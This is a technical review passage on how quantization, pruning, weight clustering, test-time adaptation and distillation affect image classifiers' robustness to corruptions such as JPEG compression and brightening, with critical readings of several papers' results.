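LSQ is far more accurate than DoReFa under the two gradient attacks but less accurate once AutoAttack is included, which would be expected if LSQ's gradients were more misleading. The shrinking gap doesn't prove this by itself, because stronger attacks lower every model's accuracy, but the change in ranking is harder to explain that way.

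Coarse rounding could also provide some real protection, because a small change to an activation disappears if the activation still rounds to the same level. The frame-by-frame results fit this idea poorly. If rounding absorbed small changes, the 2-bit network should give steadier answers than the original on slowly changing pictures, but it is six times less steady under varying brightness. The comparison isn't exact, because the changes between frames are probably larger than half a colour level, but it makes misleading gradients the more likely source of much of the gain. Researchers could test this directly by preparing adversarial images on the full-precision ResNet-18 and trying them on its 2-bit copy. Until such a test confirms the gain under attack, the loss under corruption is much better established.

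### JPEG decoders and resizing

Xiao and colleagues also tested how much the choice of image software matters, using 14 settings from *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*: three image decoders and eleven resizing methods.

Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg decode a JPEG into slightly different pixels because each implements the inverse cosine transform in its own way. Resizing can vary more between implementations. To halve an image's width, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps every second column, while area resizing averages neighbouring columns. Alternating black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide therefore become solid black or solid white with nearest-neighbour resizing, and an even grey with area resizing.

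The table again shows ResNet-18 with DoReFa on otherwise unaltered photographs, in per cent.

| Bit width | Three decoders, range | Bilinear resizing (Pillow) | Nearest neighbour (Pillow) | Lanczos (OpenCV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full precision) | 70.21–70.22 | 70.21 | 69.15 | 70.21 |
| 8 | 70.87–70.97 | 70.88 | 65.88 | 66.86 |
| 4 | 69.88–70.00 | 69.88 | 65.03 | 66.94 |
| 2 | 61.07–61.24 | 61.14 | 54.77 | 57.26 |

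The choice of decoder makes almost no difference, even at 2 bits. But switching from bilinear to nearest-neighbour resizing lowers accuracy by 1.1 points for the full-precision network and 5.0 points for the 8-bit network. JPEG compression and brightening together cause less than a point of extra loss at 8 bits, so a mismatch in resizing is the greater danger for this model. Testing clean accuracy with the original software would not reveal it.

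The additional training may have caused the sensitivity by accustoming all the quantized networks to one way of resizing. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to quantization, but if rounding were responsible, the 8-bit network should behave almost like the original. In their results, it loses about as much from the switch as the 4-bit network (4.9 points), although its grid is 16 times finer. Either way, they are right that the device should prepare images exactly as the training program did.

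### CoDA: adjusting the normalization layers

A network can also adapt after deployment using the unlabeled images it receives, which is called test-time adaptation. *Frequency Composition for Compressed and Domain-Adaptive Neural Networks* (Kwon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDA, a method for quantized networks that changes both how they are trained and how they are used.

CoDA removes fine detail from the training images. It splits each image into frequencies with a Fourier transform and rebuilds it from only the low ones. Ordinary quantization-aware training on the smoothed images follows. Kwon and colleagues reason that a low-precision network has limited capacity and should use it for broad shapes, which corruptions alter less than they alter fine texture. The smoothing lowers the clean accuracy of a 2-bit ResNet-50 from 63.35 to 61.83 per cent when the network is quantized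 with LQ, a method that learns unevenly spaced quantization levels.

After deployment, CoDA adjusts the batch normalization layers. These layers subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which keeps the next layer's inputs in the range it was trained on. The network normally uses means and variances stored during training. On foggy or noisy images the actual values differ, so the stored ones leave the activations off-centre or too spread out. An older method, NORM, recomputes the means and variances from the current batch of images.

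CoDA splits the input of each normalization layer into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. For the low frequencies it starts from the stored values and moves them slowly towards those of the incoming images:

new mean = (1 − α) · old mean + α · batch mean

It updates the variance in the same way. For the high frequencies, which were absent in training, it takes the mean and variance from the current batch alone. It then adds the two means and the two variances. Suppose the stored variance is 1.0, the batch's low-frequency variance is 0.5 and α is 0.1. The updated low-frequency variance is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the high-frequency variance is 0.2, the layer normalizes with a total variance of 1.15. The slow update keeps the low-frequency values stable even when a batch contains few images.

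Kwon and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The quantized models use LSQ. The columns without adaptation show the ordinarily trained model, so the gain includes the effect of the smoothed training images.

| Model | Mean, without | Mean, adapted | Brightness, without | Brightness, adapted | JPEG, without | JPEG, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, NORM | 27.74 | 36.22 | 55.83 | 58.69 | 46.62 | 46.60 |
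| 8-bit, CoDA | 22.59 | 36.65 | 49.15 | 53.86 | 41.78 | 48.36 |
| 4-bit, CoDA | 21.57 | 36.23 | 49.35 | 53.90 | 40.95 | 48.30 |
| 2-bit, CoDA | 19.76 | 35.25 | 46.77 | 52.84 | 38.69 | 48.13 |

With CoDA, a 2-bit ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on JPEG-compressed images than the full-precision one, with or without NORM. It still makes more errors on brightened images. The smoother training images probably help with JPEG compression in particular, because it removes fine detail that the network has learned not to rely on.

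Most of the average gain, however, comes from the adaptation. The 2-bit ResNet-50 with LQ reaches 22.23 per cent accuracy with neither part, 23.44 with only the smoothed training images, 35.98 with only the new normalization and 38.03 with both. Kwon and colleagues credit the normalization with 12.54 points and infer a strong synergy between the parts, but the normalization's gain is 13.75 points (35.98 minus 22.23). With that correction, using both parts gains only 0.84 points more than the sum of their separate gains.

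The claim that CoDA lets a quantized network overtake a full-precision one also depends on the full-precision baseline. Kwon and colleagues did not report results for the full-precision network with CoDA's normalization. With SAR, an adaptation method that updates some weights by gradient, the full-precision ResNet-50 reaches 41.49 per cent, above every quantized version. Their full-precision model is also weak, with 66.96 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 76.63 per cent for the ResNet-50 in *RobustMQ*.

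### QuAR: correcting activations before they are rounded

CoDA has to be applied during training. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) describes QuAR, a method for vision transformers that are already trained and quantized.

Post-training quantization uses a few clean photographs to set one fixed grid of levels for each group of activation channels. Under corruption, the values in some channels shift or bunch together, but the grid stays the same. If a channel's spread shrinks by half, its values fall on half as many levels, so it loses one bit of resolution. The same shrinkage wouldn't cause this loss in a full-precision network, because floating-point numbers remain precise when they are small. Cha and colleagues found that a fifth of the channels in a 6-bit transformer lost at least half a bit this way at corruption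 severity 5.

QuAR stores the mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ of each channel on clean images. During use it keeps a running estimate of the current values, μₜ and σₜ, and corrects each activation x just before rounding:

x̂ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · [(x − μₜ) · σₛ/σₜ + μₛ]

The expression in square brackets restores the clean mean and spread completely. With λ = 0.5, QuAR goes halfway.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on clean photographs, and fog changes these to 1.4 and 0.2. The full correction would change activations of 1.2 and 1.6 to 0.6 and 1.4, and half of it would change them to 0.9 and 1.5. The half correction widens the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.6, so on a grid with steps of 0.1 they differ by six levels instead of four.

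The half-correction works better than the full one because the running estimates are noisy and later layers may need some of the information that a full correction would erase. QuAR applies the half-correction only in the last four of the transformer's twelve blocks and adds a full correction just before the final classification. When Cha and colleagues instead corrected the first four blocks and omitted the final correction, the 6-bit model's accuracy was 32.12 per cent, below the 47.68 per cent it reaches with no adaptation.

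They tested a standard transformer, ViT-B, on 5,000 images per corruption, all at severity 5. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Bit width | Mean, without | Mean, QuAR | Brightness, without | Brightness, QuAR | JPEG, without | JPEG, QuAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.36 | 60.44 | 77.04 | 79.18 | 66.70 | 70.14 |
| 6 | 47.68 | 54.35 | 75.36 | 76.90 | 64.50 | 68.68 |
| 4 | 47.30 | 53.58 | 74.66 | 76.54 | 63.70 | 66.98 |
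| 3 | 28.35 | 35.98 | 63.76 | 66.78 | 51.02 | 55.50 |

The 6-bit model's accuracy rises by 4.18 points under JPEG compression but only 1.54 under brightening, where it had lost less accuracy. It rises far more under elastic transformation, from 39.34 to 55.26 per cent. With 5,000 images, an accuracy near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the brightness gain is the least certain, although both versions were tested on the same images. A run on all 50,000 images confirmed the average gain, with accuracy rising from 47.60 to 54.64 per cent.

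The 4-bit and 6-bit rows lie close together partly because Cha and colleagues used one quantization method for 3 and 4 bits and another for 6 and 8. The full-precision transformer scores 55.58 per cent on average without adaptation, so 8-bit quantization lowers its score by about one point and 3-bit quantization by 27. QuAR also adds 3.8 points to the full-precision model, so more than half of the 6.67 points it adds at 6 bits could come from a general correction for corrupted images and have little to do with the quantization grid.

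QuAR runs the network once per batch and does not change the weights. It adds about 10 per cent to the running time on a desktop graphics processor and needs only 0.17 megabytes of extra memory. Another method, SPA, reaches 59.14 per cent accuracy at 6 bits, but it takes five times as long as the unadapted model and uses 23 gigabytes of memory, more than a small device has. QuAR's gain is much smaller on a 6-bit ResNet-50, where accuracy rises from 30.12 to 31.40 per cent.

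In the main tests, Cha and colleagues applied one corruption at a time and reset the running estimates before each. When they ran the 15 corruptions in sequence ten times without a reset, accuracy at 6 bits stayed at about 53.9 per cent. A batch that mixed clean, dark and heavily compressed photographs would be harder, because QuAR would correct all of them with a single average.

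## Pruning, clustering and quantization combined for small devices

Pruning a network and then quantizing it saves memory at both steps. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested 15 compression recipes, most of which combine several steps. They adapted ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 models pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compressed each network with TensorFlow's tools, and measured its errors on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

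Their mCE divides a compressed network's errors by those of its uncompressed version, so 100 means no change and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, 31 of the 45 compressed networks scored 100 or lower. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves corruption robustness. But nearly all the compressed networks had more training than the uncompressed ones, which could explain the improvement.

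### Weight clustering

Weight clustering makes many weights share one value. The file then stores a short table of the shared values and, for each weight, an index into that table. With 16 values, each index takes 4 bits instead of the 32 bits of an ordinary weight. Quantization also limits the number of values, but it usually spaces them evenly, whereas clustering chooses values close to the original weights.

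The usual way to find the shared values is k-means. The program picks starting values, assigns each weight to the nearest one, moves each value to the average of its weights, and repeats the last two steps until the values barely change. Da Silva and colleagues use 16 clusters and a variant named k-means++, which tends to pick starting values that are far apart.

Clustering works best on a network that is already trained. TensorFlow's *Weight clustering comprehensive guide* warns that training from scratch with clustering gives poor accuracy, and that some layers tolerate clustering badly. The accuracy lost also depends on the task. Abouelseoud and Zhelezina (2021), in *Collaborative Optimizations*, report that clustering an older MobileNet into 16 values lowers its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 94.88 to 94.48 per cent, but on ImageNet accuracy falls from 71.07 to 65.30 per cent even with 32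 values. Good results on CIFAR are therefore weak evidence of how well clustering will work on harder tasks.

### The order of the steps

The full recipe prunes first, then clusters, then applies quantization-aware training (QAT), and finally converts the network to 8-bit integers. Take eight weights:

0.82, −0.05, 0.44, 0.03, −0.60, 0.08, −0.02, 0.78

Pruning to 50 per cent sparsity, the level used in this study, leaves the weights 0.82, 0, 0.44, 0, −0.60, 0, 0, 0.78. Clustering them into four values then gives 0.80, 0, 0.44, 0, −0.60, 0, 0, 0.80.

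Each step can undo the one before it. If a cluster contains four zeros and a weight of 0.10 that survived pruning, ordinary clustering replaces all five with their average, 0.02, and the zeros are lost. Sparsity-preserving clustering avoids this by keeping one cluster at exactly zero. Ordinary quantization-aware training (QAT) can also undo clustering because it updates every weight separately, so two weights that clustering set to 0.80 might become 0.79 and 0.81. A TensorFlow tutorial shows ordinary QAT losing both the zeros and the clusters, then repeats the training with a version that preserves them.

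TensorFlow's *Quantization aware training in Keras example* explains that after quantization-aware training (QAT), the weights remain 32-bit numbers until the engineer converts the network to its final format.

### Results for the 15 recipes

The table gives Da Silva and colleagues' averages over the three networks, before and after conversion to 8 bits. The first row starts from the uncompressed network. The last column gives the reduction in file size after conversion on CIFAR-10.

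| Steps before conversion | CIFAR-10 accuracy, before | after | CIFAR-10 mCE, before | after | CIFAR-100 mCE, before | after | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 84.2% | 100 | 105.5 | 100 | 109.0 | 4.1 |
| Pruning | 88.2% | 87.3% | 88.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 105.4 | 5.6 |
| Clustering | 87.6% | 86.6% | 89.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 103.6 | 6.4 |
| Pruning, clustering | 87.9% | 87.4% | 88.9 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 102.6 | 7.8 |
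| QAT | 88.3% | 73.5% | 88.1 | 141.8 | 94.6 | 117.2 | 4.2 |
| Clustering, QAT | 87.3% | 87.4% | 89.9 | 89.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 6.3 |
| Pruning, QAT | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.9 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 5.6 |
| Pruning, clustering, QAT | 87.1% | 87.1% | 92.2 | 92.1 | 100.5 | 101.2 | 8.3 |

The most robust model on CIFAR-10 is a ResNet-50 that went through all the steps. It is 8.13 times smaller than the original, with a clean accuracy of 92.67 per cent and an mCE of 76.7. The least robust is also a ResNet-50, converted to 8 bits after QAT alone, with a clean accuracy of 62.89 per cent and an mCE of 201.7, or about twice the original's errors.

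Without QAT, conversion raises the average mCE by 3 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5 to 9 on CIFAR-100. Combining QAT with pruning or clustering almost eliminates this increase. The gains over the uncompressed network are much smaller on CIFAR-100, where the full recipe leaves error on corrupted images almost unchanged.

### The effect of extra fine-tuning

Da Silva and colleagues adapted each network to CIFAR for up to 30 epochs (passes through the training images), stopping earlier if it had not improved for five. Pruning, clustering and QAT each add another stage of training. They did not apply early stopping to the pruning stage because pruning removes weights gradually. If every stage ran to the 30-epoch limit, the full recipe would add 90 epochs to the uncompressed network's 30. They do not report results for an uncompressed network given the same extra training.

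The direct conversion to 8 bits in the first row is the only recipe with no extra training. It raises the average mCE on both datasets and lowers clean accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on CIFAR-100. Every recipe that lowers the average mCE includes fine-tuning.

The uncompressed networks also had room to improve. MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 90 per cent to 94.34 after pruning, QAT and conversion. The older MobileNet in Abouelseoud and Zhelezina's experiments had already trained well, and its accuracy falls slightly, from 94.88 to 94.52 per cent, after clustering, QAT and conversion.

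*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) separates the two effects by giving unpruned networks extra training steps. On standard datasets, these networks matched or beat the best pruned ones. When the training labels contained random errors, the unpruned networks did worse on 9 of 13 benchmarks, so pruning can have a benefit of its own. However, these tests measured accuracy on ordinary images. Longer training does not always help an uncompressed network on corrupted images, as the ImageNet-C tests at severity 1 showed.

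The QAT networks before conversion are the closest thing to a control in Da Silva and colleagues' results. They had one extra stage of training and still have all their weights, though with simulated rounding. The fully compressed networks have an average mCE about 5 per cent higher than these networks on CIFAR-10 (92.1 against 88.1) and 7 per cent higher on CIFAR-100 (101.2 against 94.6). This rough comparison suggests that full compression reduces robustness somewhat, but that the extra training improves it by more on CIFAR-10.

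A proper test would continue training the uncompressed ResNet-50 on the same schedule. Fu (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression baseline algorithms*, avoids the need for this control by comparing pruning, clustering and quantization on 14 CIFAR-100 networks without retraining. Fu measures the trade-off between file size and accuracy, and the same design would work for corrupted images.

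### Clean error and corrupted error

The fully compressed ResNet-50 also improved on clean images, where its accuracy rose from about 88 to 92.67 per cent. Its clean error therefore fell from about 12 to 7.33 per cent, or 61 per cent of its former value, while its corrupted error fell only to about 77 per cent of its former value. Other networks follow the same pattern. The table sets each uncompressed network's clean error to 100, as mCE does for corrupted error.

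| Dataset | Network and recipe | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2: pruning, QAT, 8-bit | 57 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50: all steps, 8-bit | 61 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19: all steps, 8-bit | 92 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2: pruning | 111 | 105.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50: QAT, 8-bit | 309 | 201.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19: QAT | 79 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19: all steps, 8-bit | 88 | 91.5 |
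| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2: QAT, 8-bit | 162 | 130.1 |

When clean error falls, corrupted error also falls, but by a smaller proportion, so the mCE seems to reflect mainly how well each network classifies CIFAR images in general. In percentage points, however, ResNet-50 probably improved more on corrupted images than on clean ones. If the uncompressed network got more than 20 per cent of corrupted images wrong, as is likely, cutting those errors by 23 per cent gained more than the 4.67 points it gained on clean images.

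ResNet-50's starting accuracy of 88 per cent is also uncertain. Da Silva and colleagues list CIFAR-10 accuracies for the three uncompressed networks that average 83.3 per cent, but their summary gives 85.2. If ResNet-50 started at 91 per cent, its error fell by only 19 per cent on clean images and by slightly more on corrupted ones. The pattern across networks is better evidence than this one pair of figures.

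### JPEG compression and brightness

Da Silva and colleagues publish only the average over all 15 corruptions and leave the separate results to future work. An mCE of 76.7 is possible with no improvement under JPEG compression or brightening, if the other 13 corruptions average 73.1. The gain under brightening could also be larger than average. Mild brightening leaves many CIFAR images nearly as easy to classify as before, so error on them probably falls almost as much as clean error does.

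Results on real photographs are even harder to predict because the images are enlarged after they are corrupted. The networks enlarge each CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels a side, which also makes its JPEG blocks seven times as wide.

### Failures after 8-bit conversion

Converting the QAT networks lowers their average CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.3 to 73.5 per cent. Rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to be the cause, because QAT is meant to prepare networks for it, and the three recipes that combine QAT with pruning or clustering lose almost no accuracy when converted. Those recipes use modified quantization schemes instead of the default, so the problem may be how the default scheme handled the networks trained with QAT alone.

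Accuracy did not collapse in other tests with the same tools. Google's *Quantization Aware Training for Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports 77.20 per cent ImageNet accuracy for an 8-bit ResNet-50 after QAT, compared with 76.71 at full precision. The corresponding figures for MobileNetV2 are 72.79 and 72.78. In tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, Schwaiger (2022) found that compression usually reduced accuracy by less than a point, with severe losses only at 4 bits.

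Lightrun's *Low accuracy of TF-Lite model for Mobilenet (Quantization aware training)* reproduces a 2020 bug report in which a MobileNetV2 with 97 per cent accuracy did no better than guessing after conversion. The developers traced the problem to a wrong activation range in one part of the network and announced a fix. That bug is probably not to blame here, but a similar one could be. Running the same clean images through each network before and after conversion, and comparing the activations layer by layer, would locate any such fault. Until someone does this, the mCE of 201.7 is poor evidence about the robustness of 8-bit networks.

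The published figures for this recipe also contain an error. Da Silva and colleagues list 61.33 as both the accuracy and the mCE of VGG-19, although they write that the recipe's mCE exceeded 100 for all three networks. Someone probably copied the accuracy into the mCE column. ResNet-50's mCE is 201.7, so the recipe's mean of 141.8 and standard deviation of 43.5 are possible only if the other two mCEs are about 100 and 124. The average accuracy of 73.5 per cent is also inconsistent with the individual results, because it would require 96.28 per cent for MobileNetV2, more than the highest accuracy reported for any network.

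### Comparing accuracy, size and mCE

Da Silva and colleagues use a Pareto comparison to choose between recipes. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. The sizes in megabytes below are calculated from the published file sizes and compression ratios for CIFAR-10.

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | mCE | Times smaller | Megabytes |
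|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: all steps, 8-bit | 92.67% | 76.7 | 8.13 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50: QAT, 8-bit | 62.89% | 201.7 | 4.2 | 21.7 |
| VGG-19: all steps, 8-bit | 74.19% | 98.4 | 9.42 | 7.7 |
| MobileNetV2: pruning, QAT, 8-bit | 94.34% | 78.3 | 5.52 | 2.4 |

The fully compressed ResNet-50 dominates the ResNet-50 with QAT alone, because it is more accurate, has a lower mCE and shrank more. The VGG-19 shrank by an even larger factor, so it and the fully compressed ResNet-50 can both be on the Pareto front.

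Da Silva and colleagues report that no MobileNetV2 is on the front and suggest that small networks may not need further compression. But the MobileNetV2 in the table has the highest accuracy of all the CIFAR-10 models. No other model can dominate it, so by their own definition it belongs on the front.

Their measures also put MobileNetV2 at a disadvantage, because mCE and the compression ratio both compare a network with its own uncompressed version. Uncompressed, MobileNetV2 was only 13 megabytes, against 73 for VGG-19 and 91 for ResNet-50. A device has a fixed amount of memory, so absolute size matters, and the compressed MobileNetV2 takes up less than a third as much space as the compressed VGG-19 while being 20 points more accurate on clean images. For the same reason, the mCEs of different networks are not comparable. If the uncompressed ResNet-50 misclassified 30 per cent of corrupted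 images and the uncompressed MobileNetV2 25 per cent, their mCEs of 76.7 and 78.3 would correspond to error rates of about 23 and 20 per cent, so MobileNetV2 would make fewer mistakes despite its worse mCE.

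## Distilling or pruning a corruption-robust ResNet-50

An engineer can shrink a large, corruption-robust network by pruning it or by using it as the teacher of a small student. *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs* (Hoffmann, Agnihotri et al., 2021) compares the two methods at the same number of weights. Pruning produced the more robust network, though part of the difference may come from an advantage in training data.

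Hoffmann and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet categories to save computing time. All 100 are animals and 31 are dog breeds, so fur and other fine texture probably matter more here than in the full set. The clean test set has 5,000 photographs, so an error rate near 10 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. They also tested on the same categories of ImageNet-C and of ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. Their mCE, called corrupted error below, is the plain average error over all corruptions and severities, without normalising by a reference model's error. They don't report separate results for JPEG compression or brightness.

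### AugMix and DeepAugment

The most robust large networks get their robustness from training on altered images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) sends a photograph through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels. It averages the three results with random weights, then blends that average with the original. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.6 and the chains change it to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 0.44, and an even blend with the original gives 0.52. The blending keeps the picture recognizable, whereas a long chain of operations may not.

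The training program makes two such versions of every photograph and penalizes the network when its answers to the three pictures differ. Let p₀ be its probabilities for the original, p₁ and p₂ those for the altered versions, and M the average of all three:

loss = (cross-entropy of p₀ with the label) + λ · ⅓ · [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

The second term is zero when the three predictions agree. Training on blended images alone lowered a WideResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9 to 13.1 per cent, and adding the agreement term lowered it further to 11.2. AugMix leaves out brightness, contrast, noise and blur operations so that the network doesn't train on the benchmark's corruptions.

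DeepAugment distorts training photographs by passing them through damaged neural networks. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) use two networks that output images, one built to enlarge pictures and one to compress them. They send each photograph through both while zeroing, negating or otherwise disturbing some of the weights and activations, which usually leaves the object recognizable. The classifier then trains on the clean photographs and both distorted copies.

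The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet-C. Apart from clean error, the figures are corruption errors with AlexNet at 100.

| Training images | Clean error | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Brightness | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 80 | 77 | 57 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 67 | 66 | 54 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 49 | 67 | 51 | 60.4 |
| Both | 24.2% | 46 | 61 | 52 | 53.6 |

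Multiplying these scores by AlexNet's error rates converts them back into percentages. With both methods, ResNet-50's error falls from about 46.7 to 37.0 per cent under JPEG compression, but only from 32.2 to 29.4 per cent under brightening. A compressed copy of this network could therefore keep or lose a gain of about ten points for JPEG, but only about three for brightness. Oddly, the image-compressing network alone does not improve the JPEG score (78, against 77 for ordinary training), while the enlarging network alone lowers it to 67.

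### Three distillation losses

Hoffmann and colleagues used five publicly available ResNet-50s as teachers: one trained normally, one with AugMix, one with DeepAugment, one with both, and one trained partly on Instagram images. The main student was a ResNet-18. They repeated the tests with two networks designed for small devices, MobileNetV2 and MnasNet.

They compared three losses. The first is the output matching of Hinton and colleagues, in which the student reproduces the teacher's softened probabilities.

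The second, attention transfer, compares where in the picture the two networks respond. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, take a hidden layer, square the activations of all its channels and add them up at each position, which gives a coarse map of the image. In a face-recognition network, the middle layers' maps are highest around the eyes, nose and lips, and the last layers' maps cover the whole face. With Sⱼ and Tⱼ as the student's and teacher's maps at the j-th pair of layers, and ‖ ‖ as Euclidean length, the loss is:

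loss = (cross-entropy with the label) + (β/2) · Σⱼ ‖ Sⱼ/‖Sⱼ‖ − Tⱼ/‖Tⱼ‖ ‖

Suppose a map has only two positions, with values (3, 4) for the teacher and (8, 6) for the student. Dividing each pair by its length (5 and 10) gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. This distance depends only on how the activations are distributed over the picture, so the student's larger values don't affect it. The two layers can also have different numbers of channels.

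*Contrastive Representation Distillation* (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2019) argues that output matching treats each output separately and so misses how the teacher's outputs depend on one another. The paper's contrastive loss instead compares representations, the lists of numbers that the networks compute internally for a picture. It trains the student to make its representation of a beagle photograph similar to the teacher's representation of the same photograph and different from the teacher's representations of other photographs.

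### Students that saw only clean photographs

In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the students on unaltered photographs, so any difference in robustness between them had to come from the teacher or the loss. ResNet-18 had a corrupted error of 50.7 per cent without a teacher, and distillation lowered this by up to 12 points. The teacher trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment produced the most robust students with every loss and student network. For ResNet-18, the simplest loss, output matching, worked best.

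Hoffmann and colleagues argue that better clean accuracy cannot explain this gain, because the students of the most robust teacher did about as well as the other students on clean images, or worse. The size of the gain supports their argument. ResNet-18 starts with a clean error of 11.9 per cent, and no student gets much below 9.5 per cent. If a general improvement in recognizing animals reduced the error on corrupted images by the same number of points, it would account for two or three of the 12 points gained.

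It is less obvious how a student can learn to handle corruption from clean photographs. One possible explanation is that the teacher's ranking of wrong answers reflects the features it relies on. For a leopard, a teacher that relies on the spots might rank cheetah second, while one that relies on the outline might rank lion second. Training a student to reproduce the second ranking may lead it to rely on outlines, which survive noise and JPEG compression better than spots do. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

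The Instagram teacher is an exception. It had the lowest error of the five on ImageNet-R, yet its students did no better there than the others. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of training lead to different internal representations. A simpler possibility is that the teacher learned to recognize artistic renditions of objects directly from its training images. The DeepAugment paper points out that Instagram contains many such renditions, which the makers of ImageNet tried to exclude. What the teacher learned from them would hardly affect its outputs on ordinary photographs. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) concludes that a student's performance depends largely on the quality of its teacher, but a teacher's test score evidently doesn't fully measure that quality.

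### Students that also saw augmented photographs

A ResNet-18 can also be trained directly on AugMix and DeepAugment images. In the table, "augmented" means trained with both methods, and the gap is corrupted error minus clean error. The errors are percentages from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean error | Corrupted error | Gap | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
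| ResNet-18, ordinary | 11.2 | 11.9 | 50.7 | 38.8 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 11.2 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 53.6 |
| – with output matching | 11.2 | 10.6 | 26.0 | 15.4 | 50.0 |
| – with attention transfer | 11.2 | 11.1 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 51.6 |
| – with contrastive loss | 11.2 | 11.3 | 25.4 | 14.1 | 51.2 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 22.4 | 6.2 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-50, augmented and pruned | 11.1 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 45.0 |

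Augmenting the training images without a teacher cuts error on corrupted images by 22.7 points, nearly twice the largest reduction from distilling a robust teacher on clean images. An engineer who can retrain the small network should therefore try augmentation first.

Adding output matching lowers clean error by another 2.4 points and corrupted error by 2.0, so the gap between them grows slightly, from 15.0 to 15.4. This student has become better at telling animals apart but no better at coping with corruption. The clean-image students gained more robustness than their clean accuracy explains, so this student had probably already learned from the augmented images most of what the teacher could pass on about corruption.

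The contrastive loss is a partial exception. It lowers corrupted error by 2.6 points and clean error by only 1.7, which narrows the gap by 0.9 points to 14.1. It also gives the lowest corrupted error for MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, but narrows the gap there by only 0.1 points, whereas output matching widens it by 1.3 and 0.6. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, and a 0.9-point change on one network is weak evidence that the contrastive loss transfers robustness.

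Attention transfer is the least reliable of the three. It raises MobileNetV2's corrupted error from 30.4 to 31.5 per cent, perhaps because it needs a student and teacher from the same architectural family.

### The pruned ResNet-50 against the distilled ResNet-18

To compare distillation with pruning, Hoffmann and colleagues ranked the augmented ResNet-50's weights across the whole network and removed the smallest until about as many remained as in a ResNet-18. They then retrained the network on augmented images with the full learning-rate schedule. The pruned network's error on corrupted images is 20.8 per cent, which is 5.2 points lower than the output-matching student's and 4.6 points lower than the contrastive student's. On clean images, its error is 3.3 points lower than the output-matching student's, so most of the 5.2-point advantage comes from better classification in general and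 the rest from greater robustness.

Compared with its uncompressed original, the pruned network loses 1.1 points on clean images and only 0.2 on corrupted ones, an extra loss of −0.9. Pruning therefore preserved average robustness to noise, blur and the other corruptions, but the network lost 4.1 points on renditions of objects, such as paintings.

However, cutting 22.4 million weights to 11.1 million is mild pruning. It gives a sparsity of only 50 per cent, and Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost just 1.7 points of clean accuracy at 70 per cent. ResNet-18 was designed with fewer and simpler layers from the start.

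The two networks probably also differ in training data. The public teachers were all trained on the full ImageNet, whose 1.28 million images are about ten times as many as the 100 categories contain. Hoffmann and colleagues don't state that the ResNet-50 they pruned was one of these teachers, but they describe it in the same words, and its errors fall within the range they plot for the teachers. The uncompressed networks' results also suggest a difference in training data. The augmented ResNet-50 makes less than half as many errors on clean images as the augmented ResNet-18 (6.2 against 13.0 per cent), whereas on the full ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 made only about a fifth fewer errors than their ResNet-18. More training data would explain much of that difference.

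If the ResNet-50 was pretrained on all of ImageNet, the pruned network kept features learned from 900 additional categories, while the ResNet-18 student had access to them only through its teacher. A fair test would train the ResNet-50 from scratch on the 100 categories before pruning it, or pretrain the ResNet-18 on all of ImageNet before distillation.

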